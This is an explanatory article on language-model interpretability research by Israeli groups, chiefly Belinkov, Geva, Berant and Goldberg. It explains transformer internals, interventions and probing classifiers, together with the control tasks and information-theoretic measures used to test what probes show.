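# Research on language model internals at the Technion and Tel Aviv University

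## The research groups and the models they study

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. Engineers write the program that trains the network, but not the rules it uses to compute those probabilities. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions fit the training text well. Researchers in the field of interpretability study the weights and the intermediate results of a model's calculations to try to explain how it makes its predictions.

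Much of this research has come from two Israeli universities, the Technion in Haifa and Tel Aviv University, often in partnership with Bar-Ilan University near Tel Aviv. The researchers work in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Many of their early questions came from linguistics, such as whether the network inside a translation system distinguishes nouns from verbs and, if so, at which stage of the calculation. The organisers of BlackboxNLP, the field's yearly workshop, ask in their 2026 announcement, "How do we assess what representations and computations models learn?" The groups in Haifa and Tel Aviv ask more narrowly what information a model holds about a text, and which parts of that information affect its output.

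### The Technion

Yonatan Belinkov studied mathematics and Arabic at Tel Aviv University and wrote a master's thesis there on the Arabic dialect of a single town, according to his older Technion homepage. His doctoral thesis at MIT analysed how deep learning models for translation and speech recognition represent language internally. He received the doctorate in 2018 and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, according to the Israel Young Academy. He joined the Technion's computer science faculty in October 2020, according to the university's *Warm congratulations to Dr. Yonatan Belinkov on winning the 2025 Krill Prize* (2025), and is now an associate professor. When the university profiled him in *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), he was on sabbatical at Harvard's Kempner Institute. He told the interviewer that he wants to detect a model's false answers in advance and to delete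 specific knowledge from a model, such as private details or instructions for building a bomb.

Roi Reichart works in a different faculty, Data and Decision Sciences, where he is a professor and directs a natural language processing group. He did his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and came to the Technion in 2013, after postdoctoral posts at MIT and Cambridge. He specialises in causal inference, the statistical methods for separating causes from correlations, and applies it to language. In the abstract for a 2021 talk at Bar-Ilan University, he wrote that the existing tools for finding bias in a model "do not distinguish between correlation and causation". The ML Anthology bibliography lists him and Belinkov as co-authors on a 2025 paper about language model errors and a 2026 paper about image generators.

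### Tel Aviv University and Bar-Ilan

According to the Azrieli Foundation, Jonathan Berant discovered the field through a linguistics course he took during his military service. His doctoral work was on textual entailment, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. For example, if Amazon acquires a film studio, then Amazon owns the studio, an inference that people make immediately but computers long did not. Berant is an associate professor at Tel Aviv University. He writes on his homepage that he is on leave at Google in Seattle and is taking no students until summer 2026.

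Amir Globerson, a full professor, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and much of his work concerns the mathematics of machine learning. He moved to Tel Aviv University in 2015 and has also been a research scientist at Google since 2017, according to Google Research. Omer Levy took his first two degrees at the Technion and his doctorate at Bar-Ilan, then worked at Facebook's AI laboratory before Tel Aviv appointed him senior lecturer in 2020, according to his university profile, *Dr. Omer Levy*. The June 2026 edition of Tel Aviv University's *Faculty Members* lists Berant and Globerson but not Levy.

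The same list includes Dr. Mor Pipek, who publishes as Mor Geva. She finished her doctorate at Tel Aviv in 2022 and became a senior lecturer there in 2023. She also did postdoctoral work at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. She is the only one of the four whose research centres on interpretability. According to her Tel Aviv University profile, *Dr. Mor Geva*, she aims to understand the inner workings of large language models in order to make them more transparent and easier to control.

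The central figure at Bar-Ilan is Yoav Goldberg, whose background is in syntactic parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure. According to his homepage, he is also research director of the Allen Institute's Israeli branch, which the institute says has research ties with both Tel Aviv and Bar-Ilan. Geva wrote one of her best-known papers with Berant and Levy and its sequel with Goldberg, according to a list of her publications hosted by IIT Gandhinagar, an Indian university. Belinkov's laboratory at the Technion lists nine visiting speakers from Tel Aviv or Bar-Ilan between January 2024 and May 2025.

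Researchers' moves and joint projects make it hard to assign a result to one university. Belinkov did his early work at MIT and Harvard. Geva, Berant and Globerson have all held posts at Google, and members of these groups wrote several well-known papers with researchers at Harvard, MIT, the Allen Institute or Google. A paper's affiliations show where its authors worked at the time, which is often not where they work now.

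### How a transformer predicts a word

Most of the models these researchers now study are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. The early studies also covered recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, whereas a transformer handles all the words of its input in parallel. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by 2026 standards but has the same basic parts as much larger models, so its dimensions can be used as an example. If the input is "The dogs near the gate", the model has to predict the next word. The verb should be plural, such as "are", because the subject is "dogs", even though the nearest noun is the singular "gate".

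First the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and this sentence gives five tokens. For each token the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. This starting vector is the token's embedding. At this point the vector for "gate" contains no information about dogs.

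The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each part computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. If *h*(*i*, *l*) stands for the vector of token *i* after layer *l*, then

*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *m*(*i*, *l*)

where *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* that of the feed-forward layer. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The running sum for each token is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer, *h*(*i*, *l*), is an internal state, which many papers call an activation or a hidden representation. For the five tokens and twelve layers here there are sixty internal states, or 46,080 numbers in total, and most of interpretability consists of finding out what those numbers encode.

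Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads, twelve per layer in this model, that work side by side. For the token "gate", a head computes a score for "gate" itself and for every token before it, using the internal states of the two tokens and matrices that the model learned in training. It converts the scores into weights *w* that are positive and add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's internal state by another learned matrix *M* and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

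head output for token *i* = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) · *M* · *h*(*j*), summed over the tokens *j* up to and including *i*

A head that gives "dogs" a weight near 1 copies information about "dogs" into the residual stream at "gate", which might include the fact that the noun is plural.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each token separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state and passes it through a function that keeps large positive values and brings negative ones close to zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the residual stream.

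After the last layer, the model multiplies the final internal state at "gate" by its output word matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. This gives each entry a score, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities. The score for "are" is the dot product of the final state with the row for "are", which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. "Are" is more probable than "is" if its row gives the larger dot product. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final state is the sum of the embedding and the contributions of the heads and neurons. A researcher can therefore work out which contributions raised the score for "are".

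The attention heads in GPT-type models draw only on the current token and those before it. Many earlier studies use BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words, and its heads draw on tokens from both sides of the gap.

### Interventions

Researchers can study a model by observing its internal states or by intervening on it. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's input, internal states or weights, made to find out how the output changes.

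The simplest method is to replace "dogs" with "dog" in the input and check that the model now prefers "is". This tests the model as a whole and doesn't show which part of it determines the verb. To find that out, a researcher can run the model on "The dog near the gate" and save the internal state at "dog" after the fourth layer. She then runs the model on the plural sentence, replaces the state at "dogs" after the fourth layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining eight layers run as usual. If the probability of "is" rises sharply, the choice of verb depends on something in that state.

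A null result is harder to interpret. The heads in the first four layers may have copied the plural to later tokens before the overwriting, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. Even a clear positive result doesn't establish that grammatical number caused the change, because the two saved states may differ in other ways and the intervention swaps everything at once. Ravfogel, Prasad, Goldberg and colleagues tried to address this problem in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (2021). Their method alters how an internal state encodes one linguistic feature and aims to leave the rest of the state intact.

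### Information that is present and information that is used

The example sentence also shows the difference between information a model holds and information it uses, which is central to most of the arguments in this field. When the model reaches the end of "The dogs near the gate", its last internal state very probably holds the information that "gate" is singular, because the model has just read that word. A model that follows English grammar should ignore this when choosing the verb and rely on "dogs" being plural, which has to be present in the same state. A researcher who only inspects the state may find both facts equally easy to read off.

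Information is present in a model if someone can recover it from the internal states. The model uses the information if its output would change were the information different or missing. Any information the model uses must be present somewhere in the calculation, although a given method may fail to detect the form it takes. A model can also contain information it does not use, just as a recording of someone ordering coffee carries the speaker's accent, which has no effect on the coffee.

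Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* why a popular method can show that a model's internal states contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict a property such as part of speech from the model's internal states at one layer. Training the probe does not change the model or involve the model's own task. A high probe score is therefore evidence of a relation between the internal states and the property, but not evidence that the property influenced the model's output. Belinkov remarks that early work largely assumed this influence.

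Finding information in a network's internal states does not show that the network uses it, because some information can be found even in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes and several other interpretability methods can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Similarly, the standard analysis at the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. A random network has learned no grammar and uses none, but its internal states are still a scrambled copy of the input, and a classifier can learn to unscramble much of it.

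Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can mislead in this way, so intervening on a model is not enough to show what it uses. They recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit rival hypotheses. This seems right, and it is a stricter standard than a good probe score or a single successful intervention.

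Belinkov's two practical aims are to warn users when an answer is probably false and to delete knowledge from a model. For a warning, it is enough that a classifier can reliably read signs of the error in the model's internal states, whether or not the model uses them. Deletion has to target information the model uses, because erasing a readable trace that it never used will leave its answers unchanged.

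These groups' earliest studies train probes on internal states, and later ones add controls to test what a good probe score can prove. Other studies remove or swap parts of the internal states and measure the effect on the output, in some cases tracing it to a small set of heads and neurons. Others translate the model's weights into words or rewrite them to change a fact that the model gives.

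## Probes: classifiers trained on a model's internal states

A probing experiment involves two models and two sets of data, and Belinkov gives each of them a symbol to keep them apart. The original model *f* takes an input *x*, such as an English sentence, and returns an output *ŷ*, such as an Arabic translation. It learned to do this from an original dataset *D_O*. Its internal state at layer *l* is *f_l*(*x*), which for a single word is the vector called *h*(*i*, *l*) above. The probe *g* takes that state and returns *ẑ*, a guess at a property *z*, such as the word's part of speech:

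*f*: *x* → *ŷ*

*g*: *f_l*(*x*) → *ẑ*

The researcher trains the probe *g* on a probing dataset *D_P*, in which every word is labeled correctly, and reports the probe's performance on text kept aside for testing. Belinkov writes the score as PERF(*g*, *f*, *D_O*, *D_P*) because it depends on all four.

The simplest common probe is linear. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives its formula as *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the internal state, *W* is a matrix with one row per label, and *b* is a list with one number per label. This formula gives each label a score, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. If *h* has 500 numbers and there are 34 labels, the probe has only 17,034 adjustable numbers. Some researchers add a layer of neurons between the state and the scores so the probe can combine the state's numbers in more complicated ways.

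### One experiment, step by step

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, tested how well a probe could recover English parts of speech from a translation system. They trained the system to translate English into Arabic on two million sentence pairs from United Nations documents, then froze its weights. The system's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, was a recurrent network with four layers and 500 numbers per word at each layer.

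Next they ran the encoder over 38,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which annotators have marked every word with one of 34 part-of-speech tags. For each of the 908,000 words, they saved the vector of 500 numbers that the encoder computed at layer 1 and paired it with the word's tag. In a sentence beginning "The company reports", for example, the vector for "reports" would be paired with the verb tag, though the same word can also be a plural noun. The probe received one vector at a time, without the neighbouring words. If it tags "reports" as a verb here and as a noun elsewhere, the difference must come from context that the encoder has already included in the vector.

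They trained a probe with one hidden layer on these pairs. For each word, the probe computes a probability for each of 34 tags, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the correct one. On 54,000 new words, the probe was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% when it used the word vectors that enter the encoder (layer 0).

The researchers also tested a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag, without a neural network. This rule scored about 92.0%, less than half a point below the layer 1 probe's 92.4%. A network trained directly to output tags reached 95.6%. The probe's score is therefore weak evidence that the system had learned English grammar. Comparing layers is more useful because the probe design and labelled text stayed the same and only the internal state changed.

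### Why the method appealed

Older language software relied on features that people chose, such as a word's grammatical category, and a researcher could in theory check how much weight the program gave each one. Neural networks replaced these features with vectors that nobody designed. Belinkov and Glass (2018) explain in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that much early analysis aimed to find out how networks capture the linguistic concepts that older systems used as features.

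Probes suited this aim well because linguists had already annotated large corpora for parts of speech, sentence structure and meaning, and these could serve as probing datasets. Where annotated text was missing, a free tagging program could supply the labels. The experiments also took little computation, since the researcher only had to run a trained model, save its states and fit a small classifier. The same method works on any layer of any model that produces vectors, so researchers can easily compare very different designs. Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies of fixed word vectors, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. Other groups soon used it under names such as "diagnostic classifiers" and "auxiliary prediction tasks".

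### Length, content and order in sentence vectors

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues, including Belinkov and Goldberg, applied the method to vectors that represent whole sentences. Researchers had mostly compared such vectors by using them in other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, which shows which vector works better but not what it contains. Adi and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover the sentence's length, whether a given word was in it, and which of two words came first.

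They compared two kinds of sentence vector. One was the average of the sentence's word vectors, which doesn't depend on word order. The other came from an autoencoder, in which one recurrent network (the encoder) compresses a sentence into a single vector and another (the decoder) tries to reconstruct the sentence from it. They trained both on a million Wikipedia sentences, with vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers.

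For length, the probe chose among eight ranges, and always choosing the most common one would give 20.1% accuracy. The autoencoder's vectors gave 82% to 87%, and the averages 45% to 65%. The other two tasks were yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. On word order, the largest autoencoder reached 91% and the averages 70%. On word content, the small averages, with 100 or 300 dimensions, scored much higher than the autoencoder. The autoencoder's content score peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell, even though its decoder reproduced sentences better at 1,000. The researchers suspected that the larger decoder predicted likely words well enough to rely less on the vector.

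The scores of averaged word vectors on length and order are surprising because averaging seems to destroy both kinds of information. Adi and colleagues ran further experiments to explain them. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the length score only slightly, so the probe was not relying on particular words. It could instead rely on the size of the averaged vector. The values in word vectors scatter around zero, so they cancel out more as more words are averaged. If the word vectors were independent, the size of their average would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for a sentence of *n* words.

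To explain the order score, the researchers gave the probe only the two words, without the sentence vector. Its accuracy was about three points lower than with the averages. Most of the 70% therefore came from the probe learning from its training data that some English words tend to come before others. When the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence, the order score for the averages dropped to chance, while the autoencoder's scores hardly changed. Without these tests, the 70% would have looked like evidence that an average preserves word order.

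### Word structure in translation systems

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) studied single words and their morphology, or internal structure. In Arabic, for example, the definite article is a prefix, "Al-", and many plurals have a special ending. The researchers trained two-layer recurrent translation models on TED talk transcripts, mostly from Arabic, German, French or Czech into English, and probed them for parts of speech and full morphological tags. The Arabic data had 1,969 different morphological tags.

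Systems that built their word vectors from letters did much better than systems that treated each word as a single unit. For Arabic parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 95.4% with letters and 89.6% without. In an Arabic-to-Hebrew system, the gain on words not seen in training was 37.6 points. Probes on the word-based systems often mistook nouns with the article for nouns without it, but probes on the letter-based systems rarely did.

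Arabic states were most informative in the system that translated into English, less so with German and least with Hebrew, even though Hebrew's word structure is as rich as that of Arabic and might have been expected to make a system learn more about Arabic words. The researchers suggested that the English system did best because it was the better translator. However, an Arabic autoencoder reproduced its input almost perfectly, yet its states were worse for tagging than those of the translation systems, so a network can evidently do its own task very well without making parts of speech easy to recover.

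### Form in lower layers, meaning in higher layers

In the same 2017 experiments, classifiers usually tagged words most accurately from layer 1. Part-of-speech scores for layers 0, 1 and 2 were 91.1%, 93.6% and 93.5% for German, and 92.1%, 95.1% and 94.6% for French. Layer 2 was best for the Czech system with letter-based input. Systems with two layers still translated better than systems with one. The researchers hypothesised that lower layers mainly represent word structure and higher layers mainly represent meaning, but they had not tested for meaning.

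The 2018 study trained probes to predict 66 semantic tags. These tags can distinguish words that have the same part of speech, such as "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" and in "Sarah herself bought a book". The most-frequent-tag rule scored 82.0% on this task, and probes at layers 1 to 4 scored 87% to 89%, a much larger margin than for parts of speech. Layer 4 gave better results than layer 1 for every target language except Chinese. The largest gains were on words that link parts of a text, such as "and" when it joins two clauses rather than two words.

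The pattern was real but small. With Arabic as the target, the semantic score rose from 87.9% at layer 1 to 88.3% at layer 4. Part-of-speech accuracy peaked at layer 1 for three target languages, but at layer 4 for French and Spanish. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues found stronger evidence for the pattern in a larger set of four-layer systems. Probes recovered word structure best from layer 1, and the grammatical relation between two words best from layer 4, or layer 3 for French. Scores for grammatical relations rose with each layer in trained networks but fell after layer 1 in networks with random weights. A probe given all the layers did better than a probe on any single one, so the information was spread through the network.

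Liu, Gardner and colleagues, again including Belinkov, extended the comparison to six pretrained language models in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), using linear probes on seventeen tasks. The models included two sizes of BERT and several versions of ELMo, a language model from the Allen Institute whose main form is a recurrent network. Across ten scores, the best BERT probe averaged 85.1. A probe on fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, averaged 59.9, and the best earlier systems, each built for a single task, averaged 83.4.

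Their layer-by-layer results show where each property was easiest to recover:

| Property | BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 24 layers | ELMo, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 6 | 13 and 14 | 1 |
| Semantic tag | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| Detailed grammatical role | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Function of a preposition | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Whether a described event happened | 9 and 11 | 19 | 1 |

In BERT, the more abstract properties tend to peak later, although semantic tags peak together with parts of speech. The peaks are shallow, with part-of-speech accuracy in the smaller BERT staying between 96.0% and 97.0% from layer 3 to layer 12. In this version of ELMo, layer 1 was best for all five properties, whether they concerned form or meaning. Liu and colleagues argued that higher layers more likely contain some facts about meaning because those facts happen to help a model predict words than because the layers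 expressly encode meaning.

The idea that models process form before meaning has nevertheless lasted. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that large models process syntax before meaning, and partially confirms it with geometric methods. Research reviewed in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) suggests that newer models shift to abstract features earlier than BERT does. The order can also depend on training. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), further training made parts of speech easier to recover mainly in the later layers. On average, many networks tend to represent form in lower layers and meaning in higher ones, but this tendency does not establish what any particular layer does.

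### What researchers inferred from the scores

In 2017 Belinkov and his co-authors used a probe's accuracy as a proxy for the "quality" of the internal states. Other researchers described the information stored in a model as "readable", or said they were testing its "extractability". Belinkov later collected these terms in his survey and noted that they are often used without precise definitions.

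The term "quality" can mislead because it suggests a judgement on the vector as a whole. The Arabic autoencoder's states were excellent for reproducing a sentence but poor for tagging it. "Readable" and "extractable" describe a vector in relation to a particular probe, and results can vary greatly between probes. When Liu and colleagues tested whether ELMo's vectors reveal which words in a sentence are grammatical errors, a linear probe scored 29.4, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 47.5 on the same model. The best earlier system had scored 39.8.

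One way to define the amount of information without mentioning a probe is to use mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state *h* reduces uncertainty about the property *z*:

*I*(*z*; *h*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, and *H*(*z* | *h*) is the uncertainty afterwards. Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information. But a model computes all its states from the input, so the states of a layer taken together cannot hold more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. A rising probe score can mean that context has moved into a single word's vector, or that the same information has become easier for a simple classifier to use. Many researchers meant the second by "extractable", but mutual information measures only the first.

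Low scores raised a similar problem, because a probe could fail either because the information was missing or because the probe was too weak. Adi and colleagues assumed that if they could not train a classifier to predict a property, the vector did not encode it, but they qualified this to "not encoded in a useful way". To tell the two explanations apart, Liu and colleagues compared the hidden-layer probe with one of nearly the same size that first ran a small recurrent network over the vectors of the sentence. For grammatical errors the two scored almost the same, 47.5 and 48.9, so they concluded that the linear probe had been too weak.

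However, when the probe had to name the phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's syntax tree, the linear probe scored 67.5, the hidden-layer probe 78.8 and the recurrent probe 85.0. Liu and colleagues inferred that ELMo's vectors lacked the information, since the recurrent probe could learn to gather context for itself. That is reasonable for the word's own vector, but the recurrent probe also had access to the other words' vectors, which may have contained some of the information.

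## Controls that test what a probe can prove

A probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. In his review of the method, Belinkov imagines an experiment with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. He discusses five problems: what to compare a score with, which classifier to use as the probe, whether a correlation shows a cause, how well a dataset represents a task, and the need to choose the property in advance.

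### What to compare a score with

The easiest baseline for a probe to beat is a simple rule, such as always guessing the most common label. An untrained network is harder to beat. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed recurrent networks trained on several tasks, and one with its random starting weights, for parts of speech and supertags. Supertags are a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on all the available labelled data, the random network was only 3 points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags.

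When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, the random network did worse than every trained one, and even worse than the rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that a random network's state still contains information about which words are nearby, so a probe with enough examples can memorise combinations of words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single state, and the random network beat every trained network. The gap between a trained and a random network therefore depends partly on how much data the probe gets.

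### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network and randomised the labels instead. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

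As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a probe tags 950 of 1,000 test words correctly, and a probe of the same design gets 700 right when the tags are random. Its selectivity is 95.0 − 70.0 = 25.0 points. Hewitt and Liang's own results for the first layer of ELMo were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
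| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden-layer probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random tags, so its small advantage on real tags may come from a greater capacity to memorise. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one (93.0 against 92.3).

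Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer and use its identity to guess the tag. The same effect may partly explain why lower layers did better in the early translation studies, which used hidden-layer probes without this control.

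*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure of probes. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another of the study's tests suggested the opposite. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A random tag depends only on the word, and the internal state contains a lot of information about which word it represents, so the state accounts for some of that success. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the states encode the property being probed.

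Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted them to other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a successful state above a failed one. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, at 0.284, in LLaMA 3.1 8B.

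### Simple probes or the best available probe

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the numbers in a state. Any property it recovers must therefore be there in a simple form, which the model's next layer could probably read too. A more powerful probe may instead compute the property from other information. Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, whom Belinkov quotes, warned in 2018 that a complex probe might infer features the network does not use. The usual reply is that a network may store a useful property in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

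Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information *I*(*z*; *h*) between a property *z* and a model's state *h*. Researchers can't directly calculate *H*(*z* | *h*), the uncertainty about the property that remains once the state is known, but in theory a probe's average loss in bits is never smaller. Subtracting that loss from *H*(*z*) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a state that encodes the property.

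They still wanted a baseline, so they defined a control function *c*, which replaces each state with a vector for the word alone, identical in every sentence. The information gain is what the state provides beyond that:

*G* = *I*(*z*; *h*) − *I*(*z*; *c*(*h*)) = *H*(*z* | *c*(*h*)) − *H*(*z* | *h*)

For English parts of speech, the uncertainty *H*(*z*) was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given fixed word vectors and to 0.23 given the states of a multilingual BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT improved on the word vectors in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because applying a function to a state cannot add information, so this figure reflects imperfect probes trained on limited data. For the grammatical relation between two words, where context matters more, the gain was positive in every language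 and reached 0.55 bits in English.

Pimentel and colleagues argued that if BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, its states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would get the same result from any network that also keeps sentences distinct, including a random one, so it would measure something about English rather than BERT. They concluded that the field should study how easy a property is to extract, but left it to others to define ease of extraction.

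The two camps also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe rarely made this mistake. They suspected that the more flexible probe was combining two clues, the "-s" ending and the word's status as a name, that the network represented separately. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more accurate probe is still less likely to mislead overall. The two sides disagree mostly about what to measure. The most expressive probe is best for estimating total information, but that total is almost the same for every network, and measuring how easily information can be extracted requires limiting the probe. The choice between control tasks and control functions matters less, since Zhu and Rudzicz showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020)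 that the two are equivalent if the control is random.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract information from a model's internal states. In their setup, Alice has a set of states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 1/2, 3 bits when *p* is 1/8, and almost 0 when *p* is close to 1.

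They begin without a trained probe, so Alice sends a small first block at full price, which for 45 tags is log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits each. Both then train a probe on that block and use it to send the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks. The total length is

*L* = *t* · log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*z* | *h*)

where *t* is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later labels, each predicted by a probe trained on the earlier blocks. The code is short if a probe can learn the property from a few examples. Voita and Titov also tried a version in which Alice sends the probe's weights, so a complicated probe costs more, and the two methods gave similar results.

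They used Hewitt and Liang's data, with a large probe that has two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags had a much longer code length, meaning they took more bits to send. Accuracy gave this misleading result in eight of the ten probe designs tested, and code length gave it in none. In a separate experiment, replacing all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones lowered part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 only from 97.8 to 95.7, but increased the code length from 192 to 294.

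The controls can give conflicting results. Selectivity calculated from the table favours layer 2 (7.9 points, against 5.6 at layer 1), while the shorter code favours layer 1. Any claim that one layer represents parts of speech "better" should therefore be stated with the measure used. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting how accuracy changes with the probe's complexity, since either figure alone is easy to game. Belinkov also mentions methods that avoid the problem by not training a probe, such as inferring a sentence's structure from attention weights.

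### A property the model could not use

These controls all concern the probe, but even a perfect probe would not show whether the original model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) tested this by training models on data in which a property could not help with the task. The task was textual entailment, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, is false given the premise, or could be either true or false.

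From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, an entailment dataset, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense is the same in every example, it cannot help a model choose between the answers. They built similar datasets in which every subject was singular (102,452 pairs) or every object was singular (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same models on random MultiNLI samples of the same sizes, in which tense or number varied. The models were recurrent networks and a simpler design that adds up a sentence's word vectors.

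They then froze each model and trained a probe with 200 hidden neurons to recover the property from its sentence vectors. The probe's test sentences used different key words from its training sentences, so memorising words could not help. Guessing would give 50%. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe's accuracy was:

| Property | Property varies, pretrained word vectors | Property constant, pretrained word vectors | Property varies, random word vectors | Property constant, random word vectors |
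|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

With pretrained word vectors, the probe recovered tense almost equally well whether or not tense could have helped the model. Across all models and properties, the probe's results differed by at most 2.6 points between the two training conditions. The models trained on the constant data were also about as accurate or slightly more accurate at entailment on matching test pairs, which supports the assumption that they didn't need the property.

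Much of the information came from the word vectors, which another system had learned from a large body of text before the entailment training. When the researchers started from random vectors, accuracy on tense dropped by about 20 points, but it stayed above 50% and was still similar in the two conditions.

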